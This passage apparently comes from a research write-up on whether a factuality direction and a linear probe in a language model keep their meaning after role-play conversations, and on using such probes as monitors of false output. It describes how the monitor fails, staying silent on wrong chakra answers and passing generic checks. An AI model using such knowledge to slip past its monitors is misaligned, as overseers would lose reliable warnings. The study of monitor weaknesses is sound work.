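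Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer that predicted whether the answer would be "Yes". Without a conversation, steering the activations along this direction made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "No" more likely. Changed content alone does not easily explain this reversal, because the steering should still make "Yes" more likely if later layers use the direction as before.

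After the consciousness conversation, however, steering worked much as it had at the start, even though the factuality margin had flipped there too. The steering direction also differed from the factuality direction and came from a different position. The result shows that the effect of steering can depend on the conversation, but not that the code for factuality reversed.

A more direct experiment would shift the model's activations along the factuality direction at the answer word, then ask the model whether its answer was correct. If the direction kept its meaning, the shift should make a "yes" answer more likely both before and after the conversation, but if the direction reversed, the shift should make "yes" less likely after it.

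Researchers could also test whether the model still represents the real facts somewhere else by training a new probe on many conversations in which the role's claims are true only half the time. The claims would then no longer predict the facts, so a successful probe would show that the model represents the facts separately.

### Using a probe as a monitor

Developers might run a probe during conversations to warn them when a model's output is false. If the factuality direction kept its meaning, the probe could still detect what the model treats as true, but it would detect errors poorly. After the chakras conversation, Gemma answered every chakra question wrongly and the probe tended to score the wrong answers as factual, so it would often have given no warning.

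Checking the monitor with generic questions would give false reassurance, because it kept working on those. The checks need questions with known answers about the topic under discussion, asked at late turns and in a variety of roles. Training on such conversations may also help, because parts of the signal that vary between roles tend to average out. As with opposite day, this can only remove variation that the training conversations contain.

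Developers also have to decide which token positions the probe reads. Laubrock's results suggest that a probe at the answer position may need retraining after each round of post-training, while one at the positions of the text may keep working. Reading every token avoids relying on one position but gives more chances for a false alarm. If a probe gave false alarms at 1% of tokens, and these errors were independent, 63% of harmless 100-token answers would trigger at least one. Neighbouring tokens tend to produce related errors, so the real figure would probably be lower. Developers would have to measure it on whole answers, because it can't be calculated from the probe's accuracy at a single token.
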